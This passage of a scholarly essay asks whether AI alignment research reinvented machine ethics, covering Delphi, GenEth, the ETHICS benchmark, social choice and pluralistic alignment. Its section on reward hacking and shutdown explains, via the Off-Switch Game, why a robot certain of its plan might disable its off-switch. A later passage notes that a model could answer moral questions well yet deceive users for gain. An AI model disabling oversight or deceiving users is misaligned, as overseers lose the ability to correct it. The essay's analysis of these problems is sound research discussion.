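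Constitutional AI is not a reinvention of the hybrid approach. An alignment author who presented combining principles with learning as a new idea would need to cite Allen, Smit and Wallach, but one who used the combination to train a language model would probably need only to acknowledge them. Kim and colleagues objected to the 2005 hybrid approach because a good way of teaching principles does not show that the principles are right. This objection also applies to a constitution, so the earlier debate could still have been useful to Bai and colleagues.

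### Moral judgement from examples

Guarini trained a neural network on moral cases 15 years before Delphi. The Andersons' program GenEth also learned from cases. As Kim and colleagues describe it, professional ethicists stated how far each possible action satisfied or violated certain duties and which action was preferable. The program then derived a principle using inductive logic programming, which finds general rules that fit a set of examples. This approach is at least ten years older than Delphi, since the reference list of *Towards Moral Machines*, a discussion with the Andersons, includes a 2011 chapter of theirs on learning duties and principles through a dialogue with ethicists.

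| System | Source of the moral judgements | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Guarini's network | Dilemmas with accepted answers | A verdict on a new case |
| GenEth | Professional ethicists | A general principle |
| ETHICS | Written scenarios, including some from crowd workers and Reddit | A score for a language model |
| Delphi | 1.7 million judgements, mostly from crowd workers in the United States | A short verdict, such as "it's rude" |

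Guarini's network and Delphi address the same problem, predicting the right verdict on an unfamiliar case. GenEth's problem is less similar to Delphi's because the Andersons wanted a principle that someone could read and check, and Delphi has none. ETHICS is a test, although Jiang and colleagues also used part of it to train Delphi.

Delphi was far more capable than anything Guarini could have built in 2006. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save your child is acceptable, and that killing one to please your child is bad. Human judges accepted 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 without special prompting and 83.9% for GPT-3 with extensive prompting. It also made elementary mistakes, such as judging that it is wrong to steal a base in baseball.

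Much of this success came from training a very large model on ordinary text, and Guarini had no such model. Delphi was therefore more than a repeat of Guarini's experiment with more data. On the harder justice questions in ETHICS, the best result before Delphi was 38.2%. Delphi scored 69.4% after Jiang and colleagues trained it on examples from ETHICS. They gave the same training to T5-11B, the general language model of the same size that Delphi was built on, and it scored 64.7% without having seen Delphi's collection of moral judgements. On questions about duties, T5-11B did slightly better than Delphi.

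The charge of neglect is strongest when it concerns the limits of the approach. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Allen and Brett Karlan accused Delphi's builders of a "lack of basic scholarship" for using the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" without mentioning two decades of work on both approaches to machine morality. Like Allen on the podcast, they also complained that the builders had overlooked the arguments for hybrids.

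The complaint about terminology is weak because researchers in many fields speak of top-down and bottom-up methods, but the complaint about the arguments is much stronger. Guarini had conceded after his own experiment that learning from cases was insufficient, and Allen had been recommending hybrids of the two approaches for years. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the published version of the Delphi research. They wrote that a purely bottom-up model inherits the prejudices of the people who supplied the judgements, that machine morality will benefit from both approaches, and that this agrees with earlier arguments about robots. They also tested two hybrid systems.

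The 2025 paper mainly credits the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases and later added principles of justice to correct those judgements. Rawls could be a shared source, since a machine ethicist might have started from him too. But the 2021 preprint says that works on descriptive and situational ethics "largely influenced" its authors, naming Lawrence Kohlberg, R. M. Hare and Joseph Fletcher. The team may therefore have turned to Rawls later, as a justification. Regina Rini, a philosopher, was one of the authors added by 2025.

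Delphi's builders knew about machine ethics. The preprint's subtitle is "Towards Machine Ethics and Norms", it cites Moor, and it credits two papers on logic programming as predecessors. Its related work section names neither Guarini nor the Andersons, whose methods were closer to Delphi than logic programming was in that they learned from cases.

Critics of Delphi and ETHICS have raised problems that earlier machine ethicists would have recognised:

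- *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) found that Delphi's data mixed moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi called it "bad" to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and told Mormons not to drink coffee, which is a religious rule.
- *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the criticism that Delphi's builders presented it as a future source of moral judgement, when it only represented the opinions of a narrow group of people.
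- Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, questioned whether ETHICS measures what it is supposed to measure. They concluded that a valid test needs a clear account of what ethics is and how it relates to things one can observe.
- LaCroix and Luccioni argued in 2025 that no benchmark could measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers, and they think AI researchers have no right to assume that moral questions have objectively correct ones.

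The last argument goes too far for some purposes. A developer can learn something by testing whether a model recognises that torture is wrong without first settling what makes moral claims true. But the criticisms all stem from the older objection to MoralDM that a machine that agrees with people may still be wrong. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and concluded that existing evaluations focus mainly on matching human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. Researchers have therefore kept building on a method whose main weakness had already been published.

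Delphi comes closest of the four cases to reinvention. Its builders used an existing approach with much better technology, and took until 2025 to publish a conclusion that others had published long before. But they called their work machine ethics, so the earlier work was neglected mostly within their own field. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues also place research on the moral judgements of language models under machine ethics. ETHICS is better evidence about alignment, because Hendrycks and colleagues presented it as a step towards aligned AI. However, ETHICS is a test, and neither Guarini nor the Andersons had built a test that would have made it unnecessary.

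### Combining many people's values

If a machine is supposed to follow human values, its designers need to decide what to do when people disagree. Seth Baum's 2020 article "Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence" argued that society has no single combined view for a machine to discover, so designers have to choose whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Different choices can produce very different machines.

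A small example shows why combining is difficult even when the other two choices are settled. Suppose three people rank three policies:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the machine picks, a majority prefers another. Economists and political theorists knew about this cycle long before anyone wrote about machine ethics or alignment. The field that studies such problems is social choice theory.

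Machine ethicists have used its tools on the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Ritesh Noothigattu and others for combining individual preferences about such dilemmas into one decision. The method has attractive formal properties, and its designers say it can make "credible decisions", which is a weaker claim than saying the decisions are ethical. Kim and colleagues doubt that any way of adding up preferences can show what is right.

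Alignment researchers now work on the same subject under the name "pluralistic alignment". In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways a model could handle disagreement. It could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective the user asks for, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. The proceedings of a convention on AI and philosophy, listed by AISB (2025), include "Pluralism in AI Value Alignment" by Parris Haynes and Phillip Honenberger and, directly after it, a study of how language models answer moral questionnaires.

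Reinvention is a poor description of what happened, even though the problem is the same on both sides, Baum's article is earlier, and anyone who searched for "social choice" and "artificial intelligence" would have found it. Both groups could take their tools directly from social choice theory, so an alignment author who cites that theory and omits Baum has credited the source of the main idea. The answers also differ, since Noothigattu and his colleagues produce one decision from many preferences, while two of Sorensen's three options keep the disagreement visible.

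The two groups also overlapped. Sorensen, Liwei Jiang and Yejin Choi worked together on both the 2025 Delphi paper and pluralistic alignment. Baum's article discussed both the bottom-up approach of machine ethics and Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should follow the values people would have if they knew more. Because the article was partly about alignment, it would be odd to accuse alignment researchers of reinventing it.

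An alignment paper could make a narrower omission by presenting as its own discovery Baum's point that designers cannot avoid deciding whose values count. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers should say "values" instead of "ethics" because they will then ask whose values they mean. Baum had already asked that question while using the word "ethics", so the change of vocabulary is helpful but not necessary.

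### Reward hacking and resistance to shutdown

Machine ethicists had much less to offer on reward hacking and on machines that resist being turned off. "The Off-Switch Game", the paper presented at the 2017 workshop, treats shutdown as a problem of incentives. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth ten points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing ten points. Its options have these expected values:

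- act without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch itself off: 0
- let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, provided the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one. If the robot were certain that its plan was good, acting and asking would each be worth ten points. It would then gain nothing from the switch, and a small chance of the owner pressing it by mistake would be a reason to disable the switch.

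The nearest counterpart in machine ethics is probably the robot that Vanderelst and Winfield programmed to follow Asimov's laws. These laws rank a robot's own survival below protecting people and obeying them, so a robot that followed them would let a person switch it off. But Vanderelst and Winfield specified what the robot should do, while alignment researchers ask why a capable machine might find a way around the specification. That question did not arise for this robot because it looked only a few seconds ahead and did not choose its own goals or rewrite its software.

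Nallur's warning about typing errors in the robot's scores is closer to reward hacking, but reward hacking can happen without such an error. Nallur's survey also appeared in 2020, after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so alignment researchers could not have taken the problem from him.

These are different problems, so the case for reinvention fails on the first condition. Wiener, whom both fields can claim as a predecessor, gave the older warning that machines might pursue badly chosen purposes. If anyone owes citations on this subject today, it is machine ethicists who train agents with rewards and do not mention reward hacking.

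### The best case for each side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a situation, "compartmentalized coexistence", in which reinvention is likely. Two groups attend the same conferences and politely divide the work, with one handling fairness, for example, and the other alignment, but neither examines how their work fits together. Concepts from one group are then liable to reappear in the other "without cross-citation or learning", and problems that belong to both may get no attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are warning about AI ethics and AI safety in general, and they did not measure how often this happens. But machine ethicists and alignment researchers have shared conferences since at least 2017, so the description could apply to them.

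Supporters of the renaming claim can add that alignment has moved towards machine ethics. AIhub presents machine ethics as one answer to the value alignment problem, on the grounds that a machine that could make sound ethical decisions would align itself with human values. Its examples are a self-driving car facing an unavoidable accident and a hiring program that must not discriminate. When alignment researchers worked on problems like stopping a cleaning robot from breaking a vase, they could do without moral theory. Language models now give people advice about their marriages and act on their behalf, which makes it harder to separate doing what the user wants from making a moral decision.

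The best reply is that knowing what is right is different from doing it. A successful fraudster usually understands honesty very well. Similarly, a model could answer every question in ETHICS correctly and still deceive its users when it had something to gain. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, acknowledged part of this gap in their 2021 preprint, which lists as an open question how a system like Delphi could influence the behaviour of other models, perhaps by changing their training objective. Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI wanted to solve the problem of getting a model to pursue the right objective reliably, and more accurate moral judgements would not solve it.

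Wallach and Vallor's 2020 chapter *Moral machines* supports this reply, though they did not intend it to. They complained that alignment researchers rely on notions such as utility functions and agent preferences, which "do not have intrinsic ethical significance". If they are right, alignment researchers built something that leaves out ethics, rather than reinventing machine ethics.

The distinction between knowing and doing separates alignment from work on systems that only produce verdicts, such as Delphi, but not from all of machine ethics. Wallach and Vallor wanted machines with something like virtue or moral character. Good character includes a disposition to act well as well as to judge well, so they were interested in motivation too, although wanting a machine to have good character is far from knowing how to train one. Their chapter would be a direct predecessor of an alignment proposal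 to give a model a stable character instead of a list of rules.

The reply is therefore convincing for research on reward hacking, oversight and shutdown, where researchers can take the goal as given. It is much less convincing for research on which values or character a model should have. Researchers who study that cannot say that moral questions come later, because those questions are their subject.

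### Citation without a shared problem

Frequent citations do not prove that two fields share a problem, any more than missing citations prove reinvention. The introduction to the 2021 Delphi preprint begins with warnings about superintelligent AI from Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell. Jiang and colleagues then describe a model that judges everyday conduct, such as whether it is rude to mow the lawn late at night. The citations give a reason to care about machine morality, but Delphi would be the same system without them.

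A paper's argument can depend on a citation even when the two works address different problems. One way to test for this dependence is to remove the citation and see whether the argument still works. Kim and colleagues' argument would be much weaker, because they develop their position partly by explaining what is wrong with machine ethicists' proposals. Yet they insist that their question, about justification, is different from the one Allen, Smit and Wallach asked, about teaching.

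Benchmarks can raise the count even more easily. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin describe ETHICS as one of the most cited tests of how ethical language models are. A developer who reports a model's score on it will normally cite Hendrycks and colleagues. Under the counting rule, some coders would record that as a citation of both machine ethics and alignment, and others as a citation of machine ethics alone. The developer may have no interest in how a machine should make moral decisions and may only have wanted another result to report.
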